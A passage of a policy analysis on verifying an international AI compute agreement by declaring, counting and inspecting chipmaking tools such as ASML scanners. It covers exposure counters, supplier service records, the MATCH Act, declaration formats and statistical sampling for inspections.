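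Even the total number of wafers is uncertain. SMIC's utilisation rate and monthly capacity imply that it made between 3.0 and 3.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the second quarter of 2026, but it shipped 2.87 million. The difference could include unsold stock and wafers for its own research.

### Stockpiled tools

CXMT and YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, have stockpiled enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+, a Dutch technology news site, gives neither a source nor a number of machines, so this is weak evidence. It is consistent, though, with the American Enterprise Institute's estimate of Chinese purchases, which far exceeds what current advanced production seems to need. CXMT's machines matter more for AI because the company makes DRAM, but YMTC could sell or lend its scanners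 to another company.

Delivered machines can take a long time to become useful even when nobody is stockpiling. Malik reports that ASML shipped its first high-NA scanner in the last quarter of 2023, but the machine did not expose a wafer until the third quarter of 2024. Later high-NA scanners should start sooner because the type is no longer new.

### Measuring use at the machine

Baker suggests putting in-line instruments on chipmaking machines or their power systems to catch under-reported output. He would also monitor what fabs buy and watch their exits for undeclared shipments of chips. He judges that these instruments, combined with searches for hidden machines and checks on declared chips, could have at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempt to move chips to undeclared sites. He bases this judgement on experience with nuclear agreements, not on trials in fabs, and he does not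 specify what the instruments would be.

An exposure counter is the most direct option for measuring a scanner's actual use. In the example month it would read 72,000, the scanner's true number of passes. The total would reveal how busy the fab was, which its competitors and customers would like to know. A full log could also reveal the masks, the doses and the number of fields on each wafer. The fab's owner could alter an ordinary software log because it has access to the machine. Inspectors would trust the count more if it came from their own sealed sensor at the point where wafers enter the scanner.

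Inspectors could also count the pulses fired by a scanner's light source. Sun reports in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)* that SEMI added pulse counts to E10 as a measure of the work done by the lasers in exposure equipment. Every exposure needs light, so a fab could not hide production as long as no one tampered with the counter. But the number of pulses per wafer depends on the dose and the number of fields. If a more sensitive resist needed 20% fewer pulses, the same total would cover 25% more wafers. Reading both the pulse and wafer counters would solve this problem, but dividing pulses by wafers would reveal information about the fab's dose.

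Event logs record when a tool changes state, so they would show whether a low exposure count came from the tool sitting idle or running slowly. If the log for the scanner in the example showed 480 busy hours and the count was 72,000 passes, the scanner averaged 150 wafers per hour while busy. The log would also show how often the scanner broke down.

The weakness of these logs is their labels. A SEMI standard called E116 lets factory software track states automatically. One such program, described in Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, converts "busy" into productive time, "idle" into standby and "blocked" into unscheduled downtime. Those three signals alone don't separate experiments from production. Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification* explains that fabs can also define their own sub-states within E10, so an owner could record AI chip production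 as engineering. Inspectors would do better to count every busy hour, however the fab labels it.

Electricity use reveals little confidential information, but a meter for the whole site would barely show whether one scanner was running. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* puts an EUV scanner's consumption at up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 megawatts, and EUV tools' share of a fab's electricity at only about 11%. In a fab with ten of them, switching one off would lower the site's consumption by about 1%, which a change in the weather could hide. A separate meter on each scanner would work better. But a scanner on standby presumably still draws power for its pumps and cooling, so the meter would be better at confirming a complete shutdown than at counting wafers.

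Resist use tracks the number of passes more closely, because a fab normally has to coat a wafer each time it exposes it. If each coating took 2 millilitres (an invented figure), the 72,000 passes in the example would need 144 litres. A fab that used only 1.5 millilitres per coating could make 96,000 passes from the same purchase. It could also stockpile resist beforehand, though resist has a limited shelf life. Deliveries would show which resists a fab uses, and so reveal something about its process. Etch and deposition gases are less useful, because the amount per wafer varies with the recipe and fabs use the same gases for many products.

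Worn parts give a rough record of use over several months. An EUV scanner's collector gets dirtier as the source runs, so several replacements in a year would be hard to square with an owner's claim that the machine was idle throughout. But an owner could stockpile parts or buy copies, and parts can fail early. Suppliers may also have remote data from the machines.

A cheating state would have to falsify several of these measurements consistently, which would be harder than altering one. Inspectors could not tell from any of them whether a wafer carried phone processors or accelerators.

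### Whether this is still a tool declaration

If all of a state's scanners had exposure counters, the state would in effect be declaring its output, in passes instead of chips. A reliable count would cut the uncertainty in the number of 3 nm wafers from a factor of 6.4 to about 1.3, the spread in passes per wafer. It would not reduce the uncertainty in converting wafers to AI chips.

Inspectors would need the list of tools as well as the counter readings, to know which machines should have counters and to work out how many chips the state could make if it used all of them. But with counters, fabs would lose some of the privacy that made tool declarations attractive.

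One compromise would be to install counters only on scanners that the state declares idle. These should read zero, apart from an agreed allowance for test wafers, and a zero reading would reveal nothing about orders or recipes. The counters would also support a lower upper limit on output. The 90 immersion scanners that Chinese firms bought in 2024 could expose about 6.4 million 7 nm-class wafers a year, by the American Enterprise Institute's figures. If China declared 60 of them idle and the counters confirmed it, the limit would fall to 2.1 million while they stayed idle.

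### How quickly idle tools could make AI chips

An idle scanner adds nothing to current chip output, but a state could use it if it broke the agreement. The delays in the table are rough estimates and assume that the rest of the production line can process the extra wafers.

| State of the scanner | What has to happen first | Delay before extra AI wafers start |
|---|---|---|
| Standby, in a fab already making AI chips | More wafers arrive | Hours |
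| Engineering, in the same fab | Experiments stop | Hours to days |
| Producing other chips on the same process | The fab changes masks, or has new ones made | Days if it has the masks, otherwise weeks or months |
| Down | Engineers finish the repair | Hours to weeks |
| Installed but not qualified | The fab runs test wafers and obtains any missing tools | Weeks to months |
| Crated | The fab finds cleanroom space, then assembles, tests and qualifies the scanner | Many months, or years without a cleanroom |

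Chipmakers already move capacity between customers for commercial reasons. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC changed its allocation in the third quarter of 2026 because Chinese demand was growing faster than other demand. Moving a fab from 28 nm to 7 nm would take much longer, because the fab would need more deposition and etch tools and a working 7 nm process.

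Higher utilisation could add a large amount of output. Suppose a state has 100 EUV scanners rated at 230 wafers per hour, with 90% availability and 80% utilisation. Raising utilisation to 95% would add 27 million passes a year, enough for almost 14 gigawatts of AI chips at Patel's 2 million passes per gigawatt. The state would gain about as much by upgrading 100 scanners from 195 to 230 wafers per hour, but raising utilisation would need no new scanner hardware.

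Running scanners closer to full capacity would make wafers wait longer. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals, the average wait is the processing time multiplied by *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is utilisation. A batch of wafers, called a lot, therefore waits on average four times its processing time at 80% utilisation and 19 times at 95%. A fab with many interchangeable scanners would have much shorter queues, but waits would still grow as it approached full use.

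A shortage of HBM or packaging capacity could also delay the extra accelerators, as could low initial yields if the fab had never made a chip that large. Even without these delays, a wafer would spend 14 to 20 weeks in production. Exposure counters would record the extra passes from the first weeks, so inspectors who read them monthly could notice the increase about two to four months before the first additional chips were finished.

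## What equipment suppliers know about the tools in the field

Companies that make chipmaking tools already keep records of their machines, although no inspectorate has fitted exposure counters to a fab's scanners. A supplier knows where it delivered each machine and what its own engineers have done to it since. Inspectors could check a state's declaration against these records, which the state did not write.

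### One scanner's records

The table follows a scanner from the first order to the scrapyard.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A company wanted the scanner | Whether it ever arrived |
| Export licence | A government approved the sale to a named buyer | Whether the supplier shipped it |
| Shipment | The scanner left for a particular address | Whether it stayed there |
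| Installation | The supplier's engineers assembled it at a known site | Whether it works |
| Acceptance test | It worked that day, at a measured speed and overlay | How much the owner uses it |
| Service visit | It was still there, in a known condition | Where it was between visits |
| Spare parts | Something wore out, or the owner is building a stock | Which machine the parts went into |
| Upgrade | Its configuration changed on a known date | Later changes by anyone else |
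| Relocation | Its new site, if the supplier moved it | Moves without the supplier |
| Resale | Its new owner, if the supplier took part | Private sales |
| Scrapping | The owner says it is gone | Whether its main parts survive |

The early records are weak evidence that a machine exists. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), so ASML had a buyer but made no delivery. Licences are useful because a government holds its own copy. In September 2024 the Netherlands announced it would require them for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion models, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. Inspectors could check ASML's shipments of those models against Dutch files.

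Acceptance tests and service visits are much better evidence, because someone from outside the fab has seen the machine in person. The American Enterprise Institute report says that DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this on site in China. If ASML visited every scanner at that interval, its last sighting of each one would be three months old on average. An owner who moved a scanner the day after a visit would have almost six months before an engineer found it missing. Reuters' *US tells ASML it's concerned* reports ASML's statement that EUV scanners need constant upkeep from its employees, so ASML should be less likely to lose track of those.

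Suppliers can learn about tools in the field from both the parts they ship and the parts customers return. In 2025, ASML reused 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories. A returned worn part is some evidence that a scanner has been running. If a customer keeps ordering parts but stops returning the old ones, it may be repairing the old ones itself to keep another machine running.

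Records of old machines are probably the least reliable. ASML says about 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, so it must track them somehow, but it could have estimated that share without checking every machine.

### What data leaves the fab

ASML's publications show that it collects figures from individual scanners. Maas and colleagues counted the wafers exposed on individual EUV scanners, so they must have had customers' data on each machine. ASML's figure for the best days of its immersion scanners must come from similar data.

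None of this shows that ASML can monitor a scanner in real time. A customer could send the counts once a month, or an engineer could copy them during a visit, and some customers may share nothing. ASML has not sold EUV scanners to China, so the figures for those machines don't show what Chinese fabs share.

A scanner's logs record faults, the condition of the light source and the exposures the scanner makes. Service engineers need much of this to diagnose a problem, but they rarely need to know which chip was on the wafer, so a fab can remove the names of masks and recipes before it shares a log. The fab normally controls the network its tools run on, so it can give the supplier a permanent connection, a temporary one to fix a particular fault, or only a log file.

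Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron also sell service contracts and remote support for their deposition and etch tools. How much they learn about a fab depends on what the customer buys. A supplier that maintains every chamber will know far more than one that only sells spare parts.

How much a supplier knows also depends on its nationality. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* notes that the main supplier countries restrict maintenance differently, and that American companies generally face the stricter limits. ASML therefore probably knows more about Chinese fabs than Applied Materials or Lam does.

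### Comparing a declaration with a supplier's records

Suppose a state declares 100 immersion scanners, and the supplier's records list 104 there on the same date. Inspectors compare the lists by serial number and get the results below (all the numbers are invented).

| Result | Scanners | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything agrees | 88 | | |
| Same scanner, different site | 3 | The supplier's record is old | The owner moved it to avoid an inspection |
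| Same scanner, different configuration | 4 | A clerical error | A secret upgrade |
| Only in the declaration | 5 | Bought second-hand, or made by another supplier | A false entry that covers for a hidden scanner |
| Only in the supplier's records | 9 | Scrapped, sold abroad or still in transit | Hidden |

The totals differ by only four, but 21 scanners have discrepancies that need explaining, including 14 that appear on only one list. If the supplier gave inspectors a national total without serial numbers, most of these discrepancies would cancel out.

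Inspectors would start with the nine scanners missing from the declaration. The owner might produce scrapping records for three, two might turn up in another state's declaration, and two might be in crates at a port, leaving two unaccounted for. At the record rate of 1.5 million passes a year each, two immersion scanners could process 34,000 to 88,000 wafers a year on a 7 nm process. At 13 working dies per wafer, as assumed earlier for SMIC, that would be 450,000 to 1.1 million dies the size of the H100's, compared with Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. To get a safe upper limit on output, inspectors would have to count both scanners as working.

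A state could also use a broken scanner to hide a working one. It could attach the working scanner's serial plate to the broken one and report the broken one as scrapped. The serial numbers on the two lists would then agree. To catch this, inspectors would need to compare the serial numbers of the lens, the wafer stages and the light source with the supplier's records of what it built and repaired.

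The comparison works best if every state takes part. When an owner sells a scanner to a country outside the agreement, the inspectors have only a bill of sale, and the buyer could send the machine back under another company's name.

### Where suppliers lose track

Chipmakers sell old tools through brokers as well as back to the manufacturers. ASML may hear of such a sale only when the new owner asks for parts or help, and a buyer who wants to hide the tool may never ask. A scanner can also escape notice if it is bought as parts. According to the American Enterprise Institute report, China could buy components through other countries and assemble them at home, though this would be much harder than buying a complete machine.

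Owners can also keep a scanner running without its manufacturer. The same report says that Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own software for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. IO+ claims that yields at Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but it gives no source. Even if that is right, a fab could keep making chips for a year or more after ASML could no longer monitor it.

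Outsiders do not know how many scanners China has. IO+ puts the number of DUV machines running in Chinese fabs at more than 300. The Hindustan Times article *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both figures probably count only immersion scanners, because ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners of all types in 2024 alone, and Chinese companies accounted for about 40% of its equipment sales that year.

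ASML could presumably give a much better number, but suppliers normally treat their customers' purchases as confidential. An agreement would have to release them from that duty of confidentiality. China would have to release them explicitly because, under decrees it adopted in 2026, foreign companies can face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A treaty that China had signed would not be a foreign sanction, but ASML would want written confirmation of this before handing over a list of SMIC's scanners.

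Suppliers have their own interests. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has reason to avoid offending its customers there. It also depends on governments that China distrusts. According to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*, the United States has pressed allies such as the Netherlands not to renew licences for DUV scanners bound for China. Beijing could reasonably ask whether those governments had influenced ASML's records. Inspectors would be more convincing if they collected customs files, supplier records and the fab's paperwork separately and showed that all three agreed.

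### Chinese-made scanners

Foreign records will not cover scanners that China builds itself. In July 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that China had begun mass production of DUV scanners. Its later article, *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), cites The Information, an American news site, as reporting that five machines are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers. It also cites Reuters as reporting that a state company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads the work, with specialists from two Chinese lithography firms, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment.

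These numbers are planned production, not deliveries. Throughput and overlay are also missing, so nobody can tell how many ASML scanners the new machines would replace. CNews itself says that Chinese lithography companies cannot yet fully meet demand from Chinese chipmakers.

If the plan succeeds, the 25 scanners would add about 7% to a fleet of 340 by the end of 2027, which is a small gap in the foreign records. If China reached 100 a year by 2030, as Patel guesses, those records could miss a large part of its fleet within a few years. The gap is already bigger for other tools. According to the Hindustan Times article, the broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

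Shanghai Aishengna would have delivery and service records, but it belongs to the state whose declaration inspectors would be checking, so a match between its records and the declaration would prove little. Foreign component makers might be a better source. If every Chinese scanner needed an imported laser or lens, the number of those parts sold would set an upper limit on the number of scanners. That check would stop working once China made the parts itself, or if other countries stopped selling them.

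### The claim that an EUV scanner reached China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV scanner to China, or any component specially designed for one. It pointed out that the machines are few, that they need its staff to keep them running, and that the most advanced weigh 180 tons. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) noted that Washington had at the time presented no public evidence for its suspicion.

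ASML's statement covers its own shipments, so it does not rule out that a customer elsewhere sold or moved a machine. The point about upkeep is stronger, since ASML would probably notice if a working scanner in Taiwan or South Korea no longer needed service. It is weaker for early EUV machines that customers have retired, because ASML may have no reason to visit those.

Inspectors could settle a claim like this by accounting for every EUV scanner ASML has built, including retired ones. Only a few hundred exist, at a small number of sites. A complete list of serial numbers, with the date an ASML engineer last saw each machine, would show which ones to look for. But ASML would be supplying evidence in its own defence, so inspectors would have to see at least a sample of the machines in person.

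Such a list could not rule out a scanner built by someone other than ASML. Qubit's *USA* (2026), relaying an earlier Reuters investigation, says that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen assembled a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers. Some of the parts reportedly came from older ASML machines, and others from second-hand markets through intermediaries that concealed the real buyer. The American suspicion may have grown out of this project, though that is a guess. A prototype is a long way from a production scanner, but it could become one without appearing in ASML's sales records, so the place to look for it would be records of scrapped machines and used parts.

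### Whether ASML can switch scanners off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Its unnamed sources said that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion. ASML declined to comment. The story concerned EUV scanners, so it is not evidence that ASML can switch off the immersion scanners in China.

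Nobody has shown publicly how a shutdown would work. ASML might have to send a command over a live connection, or the scanner's software might stop unless someone renewed it. Either way, ASML could have the power to stop a machine without being able to see what it was making.

A state that feared a remote shutdown would have good reason to disconnect its scanners from any outside network. ASML would then lose whatever remote data it had been getting, which could leave inspectors with less information. An agreement that relied on remote data would need a link that carried readings out of the fab but no commands in. Even then, the state would have to trust that the scanner contained no hidden timer set to shut it down.

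### The MATCH Act and the cost of ending service

The United States is considering a law that could cut ASML off from many of its scanners in China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries a deadline to match American export controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies, partly through its control over American components.

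Members introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version on 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

| Provision | As introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| New tools for listed Chinese fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
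| Servicing at those fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Scanners | Names all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay | Refers to existing export-control categories |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Names both | Names neither |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

An official could read the bill's change to servicing as allowing most service or almost none. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that applications to service tools would no longer face a policy of denial. But the committee version requires officials to certify each year that they review these applications "under the same standard" as exports, which face a presumption of denial.

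*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X opposing the act, describes the Senate's version as an amendment that kept the 150-day deadline and covered every immersion scanner. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) adds that the Senate proposal kept the policy of denying service licences.

The act was not yet law in early December 2026, but it was much closer to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Eastland's sources, companies would need American permission to service restricted tools, but servicing would not be banned outright.

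Supporters of the MATCH Act want to stop China from making advanced chips with the machines it already has. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) reports that its chairman, Brian Mast, said China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years.

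The Dutch government calls the act's reach beyond American borders unacceptable and wants to decide on licences case by case. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that his government was working to stop the act from passing. If that fails, according to a trade expert cited in CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026), the European Union might use its blocking statute, which protects European companies from other countries' sanctions laws. ASML could then face conflicting American, European and Chinese rules.

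ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. He also warned that a full servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, about 3–4% of its total 2025 revenue, so Dassen's figure must include lost sales of new scanners.

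For an AI agreement, the bigger loss would be information. Both House versions define servicing to include installation, repair, diagnosis, software updates and training, "whether in-person or remote". If the United States blocked all of these, nearly every record in the first table from installation onwards would stop for the affected fabs. ASML would still know which tools it had delivered, but not which were working or where they were.

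Suppose ASML had a perfect list of 340 scanners on the day a ban began, and over the next two years the owners stripped a fifth of them for parts to keep the other 272 running. Inspectors without newer records would have to assume all 340 still worked, and would overstate the fleet's capacity by 25%. The ban would have reduced China's output, but outsiders could not tell by how much.

After the United States restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, American toolmakers including Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC, so they could no longer observe first-hand the tools they had sold the company.

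A ban could also help China's own scanner makers. The Hindustan Times article quotes a lithography veteran, writing under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein, who says unserviced scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. This is one person's prediction, but it describes the worst outcome for inspectors, who would lose track of the old scanners while the number of new ones they could not trace grew.

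If ASML needed a licence to service a scanner in China, it would have to tell officials which scanner it was and where, so each application would create a dated record outside China. These records would be useful only if officials approved enough applications for fabs to keep asking ASML for service. The records would also belong to the United States or one of its allies, which might not share them with an international inspectorate.

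An AI agreement could go further and tie service to the declaration, so that ASML would maintain every scanner on a state's list and no others. This would give owners a reason to declare their machines. The incentive would be strongest for EUV scanners, which need the most maintenance, and would weaken for immersion scanners as Chinese companies learned to maintain or replace them.

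## What a declaration would list and how inspectors would check it

The parties would have to agree on what information a state's list includes about each machine before ASML could service only the listed scanners. No agreement has set a format yet. The two invented entries below describe a scanner and an etch tool in the same fab.

### A specimen entry

| Field | EUV scanner | Etch tool |
|---|---|---|
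| Serial number | S-0417 | Frame E-2208, chambers E-2208-1 to E-2208-4 |
| Model and configuration | NXE:3800E, 230 wafers per hour | ICP etcher, six positions, four single-wafer chambers |
| Site and bay | Fab 2, bay 14 | Fab 2, bay 31 |
| State | In production | Three chambers in production, one under repair |
| Date installed | September 2024 | May 2022 |
| Last upgrade | February 2026, from 195 wafers per hour | June 2025, fourth chamber added |
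| Process family | Advanced logic with EUV | Advanced logic with EUV, silicon etch |

A declaration would need to list a serial number for each chamber of an etch tool, because owners add and swap chambers. Every field in the declaration would be useful to inspectors, but also to a competitor.

| Field | What inspectors need it for | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Finding the same machine in the supplier's records | Little from one number, but a full set hints at the supplier's sales |
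| Model and configuration | Weighting the machine by its speed | Which equipment and options the fab has bought |
| Site and bay | Finding the machine, and noticing if it has moved | The layout of the fab |
| State | Separating current capacity from idle capacity | How much spare capacity the fab has, which helps customers bargain |
| Date installed | Matching the entry to delivery records | How fast the fab is expanding |
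| Last upgrade | Keeping the machine's weight up to date | How much speed the fab has gained, and when |
| Process family | Choosing the conversion factor | How the fab divides its tools between products, and part of its recipe |

The process family is the most sensitive field and the hardest to check, since a fab can change a tool's process without changing the tool. For scanners, inspectors could do without it by assuming the process with the fewest passes, though this would loosen the upper limit on output. For deposition and etch chambers, a full list could reveal how many layers the fab makes with spacers, so the parties could use broad categories such as "advanced logic" and "DRAM". Only the inspectorate would see the entries for individual chambers, and other governments would receive totals for each site.

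Baker argues that this much detail helps even if a state intends to lie, because it makes lies easier to disprove. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, other states would need to know about many of its bases to show that the total was false, but one inspection could be enough if it reported the number at each base. In the same way, inspectors would only need to visit bay 14 to disprove a claim that it holds eight scanners, while they might have to visit every fab to disprove a national total of 100.

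### Three ways to make chips in secret

Baker distinguishes three routes to secret production and suggests several checks for each.

| Route | Baker's checks | What a tool count would show |
|---|---|---|
| Declared machines make more chips than the state reports | Instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, monitoring of what leaves the fab | Nothing |
| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Searches for extra machines, checks of the floor plan, purchase records, monitoring of what enters and leaves | The extra machines, if inspectors can enter every room |
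| The whole fab is undeclared | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, challenge inspections | Nothing directly, though suppliers' records may show that machines are missing |

Counting tools does not help detect under-reported output, but in-line counters could catch it, as could monitoring at the fab's gates, an idea Baker takes from nuclear arms control. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither group went inside, because they only had to measure, weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

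Gate monitoring would work well for scanners entering a fab, since even the crated parts are large, but badly for chips leaving it. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which holds 975 processors at the 39 working dies per wafer assumed earlier for the H100. The logic chips for 100,000 accelerators would fill about 103 carriers, which would easily fit in one truck. Inspectors would have to open nearly every package and then tell accelerator wafers from phone wafers.

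Inspectors looking for undeclared machines in a declared fab first need to know that they have seen every room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, requires states to submit floor plans. It checks these by eye, with simple measuring tools and with satellite images, both during construction and afterwards. In a fab, inspectors could measure the building from outside and compare its area with the total area of the declared rooms. If the building covers 20,000 square metres and the declared rooms account for 18,500, the owner would have to explain the other 1,500. Inspectors should also check the floor below the cleanroom, which normally holds the large laser that drives each EUV scanner's light source. If they found nine lasers but only eight declared scanners, the owner would have to explain the extra laser.

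Purchase records can expose a false account even when inspectors find no machine. Baker writes that Syria told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A fab's photoresist purchases could contradict its declaration in the same way.

Inspections at declared sites would not find a secret fab. Scher and Thiergart think building a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. Secret nuclear facilities have been detected mostly by intelligence agencies. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

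Confirming a tip usually requires an inspection. A challenge inspection lets inspectors visit almost any site in a country on suspicion, but governments may be unwilling to ask for one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 33 arms control treaties, write that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the suspected violator. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could have a worse problem, because its Executive Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own fabs.

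Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. For chipmaking tools, the trigger could be a scanner that appears in a supplier's records but that no state has accounted for within 30 days. Inspectors could then visit its last known site without any government having to make an accusation. Even if they didn't find the scanner, they would learn whether the site's records explained where it went.

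### Counting scanners and sampling chambers

Inspectors can check every scanner at a site because there are few of them and each is large. If each check took ten minutes (an invented figure), 30 scanners would take five hours and 400 etch chambers would take about 67 hours. Checking a sample of 50 chambers would take a little over eight hours.

A false entry for one immersion scanner can also distort the estimate as much as false entries for about 11 etch chambers, because that is how many chambers one scanner keeps busy on the 7 nm process considered earlier. Sampling is poor at finding a single false entry. If one of 30 scanner entries is false, inspectors who check 15 at random will find it only half the time.

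Sampling works much better for chambers. Suppose a fab declares 400 chambers and describes 20 of them wrongly, and an inspector checks 50 at random. The chance that the first one is correct is 380 in 400. If it is, the chance for the second is 379 in 399, and so on for all 50:

> chance of finding no false entry = 380/400 × 379/399 × … × 331/351 ≈ 6%

The inspector therefore has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. That is slightly better than the IAEA's 90% standard for detecting diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials from declared sites.

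| False entries among 400 | Chance that a sample of 50 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 43 |
| 10 | 74% | 82 |
| 5 | 49% | 147 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 360 |

Baker similarly argues that random checks of chips work when a violation involves many chips and compliant chips do not vastly outnumber them. If only a few chamber entries were false, inspectors would probably miss them, but those chambers would add little to output.

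The 94% chance holds only if an inspector who sees a wrongly described chamber recognises it. A false model number is easy to spot, but a false process family may show only in the chamber's software. If ten of the 20 false entries showed only in software that the inspector couldn't see, the chance of detection would fall to 74%.

Sampling from the declared list also cannot find chambers that are missing from it. To find those, inspectors would have to pick chambers at random on the fab floor and look them up on the list. If the fab had 420 chambers and 20 were not on the list, checking 50 would find at least one of the 20 about 93% of the time.

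Inspectors would need to check more than serial plates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors visit data centres and compare the serial numbers on chips with those reported to the US government. It also warns that owners can fake what inspectors see, citing the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The owner of a fab could send an etch tool to a secret site and leave an empty shell with a copied plate in its place. To guard against this, inspectors could ask to see some of the machines process a test wafer.

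The number of visits looks manageable. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. Four visits a year to each of 80 fabs would total 320, while the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year. Other memory makers and packaging plants would add to the total, and a fab visit could take longer than a typical nuclear inspection.

### Access to the cleanroom

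A state that reveals information to prove its compliance may make itself less secure, a trade-off that Harack, Trager and colleagues describe in *Verification for International AI Governance*. For a fab, the main worry is that inspectors will learn how it makes its chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors' access.

Inspections could follow the example of START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The host escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest. Inspectors could test the equipment for sabotage. A fab would have an extra reason to supply the equipment, because anything from outside can carry dust into the cleanroom. It could keep a camera there for inspectors, who would test it on a printed chart and use it only to photograph serial plates and the outlines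 of machines. The inspectors would still have to choose which bays to visit, because escorts could otherwise steer them away from a hidden machine.

Before a visit, the fab could switch off screens that show recipes, cover the labels on wafer carriers and put a sheet over an experimental tool. But a sheet can also hide an undeclared machine. One solution is to let inspectors look under any cover large enough to hide a listed tool, similar to the size rule for trucks at Votkinsk. Most small equipment could stay covered if the list included only scanners, but adding HBM bonders, which take up about as much floor as a large desk, would let inspectors look under nearly every cover.

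Some checks would be too intrusive for most fabs. Baker considers inspecting chipmaking machines to make sure they build required security features into each chip. He expects this to be harder and more disruptive than inspecting the finished chips, and to raise stronger concerns about secrecy. Confirming that a machine exists and matches its entry in the declaration requires much less access.

Fabs would also care who the inspectors were. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, states inspected each other under 95% of bilateral agreements, while 47% of multilateral ones used inspectors from an international institution. A chipmaker would probably prefer an institution's inspectors to officials from a rival's government, but those inspectors could later take jobs with competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI companies to lure inspectors away with higher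 pay, and chipmakers could do the same. Barring inspectors from the industry for a few years after they leave would reduce the risk but make them harder to recruit.

### Moving and scrapping tools

A declaration is only accurate on the day the state makes it, so owners would have to report each move. Baker would allow AI chips only at certain kinds of declared site, or in transit for a limited time. The same rule for tools would give every serial number one location on any date. For example, the owner of scanner S-0417 might give 30 days' notice of a move from Fab 2 to Fab 5, then confirm its arrival by a deadline. Owners could easily give a month's notice, because they have to plan scanner moves well ahead. Baker also suggests cameras and GPS devices for vehicles in transit.

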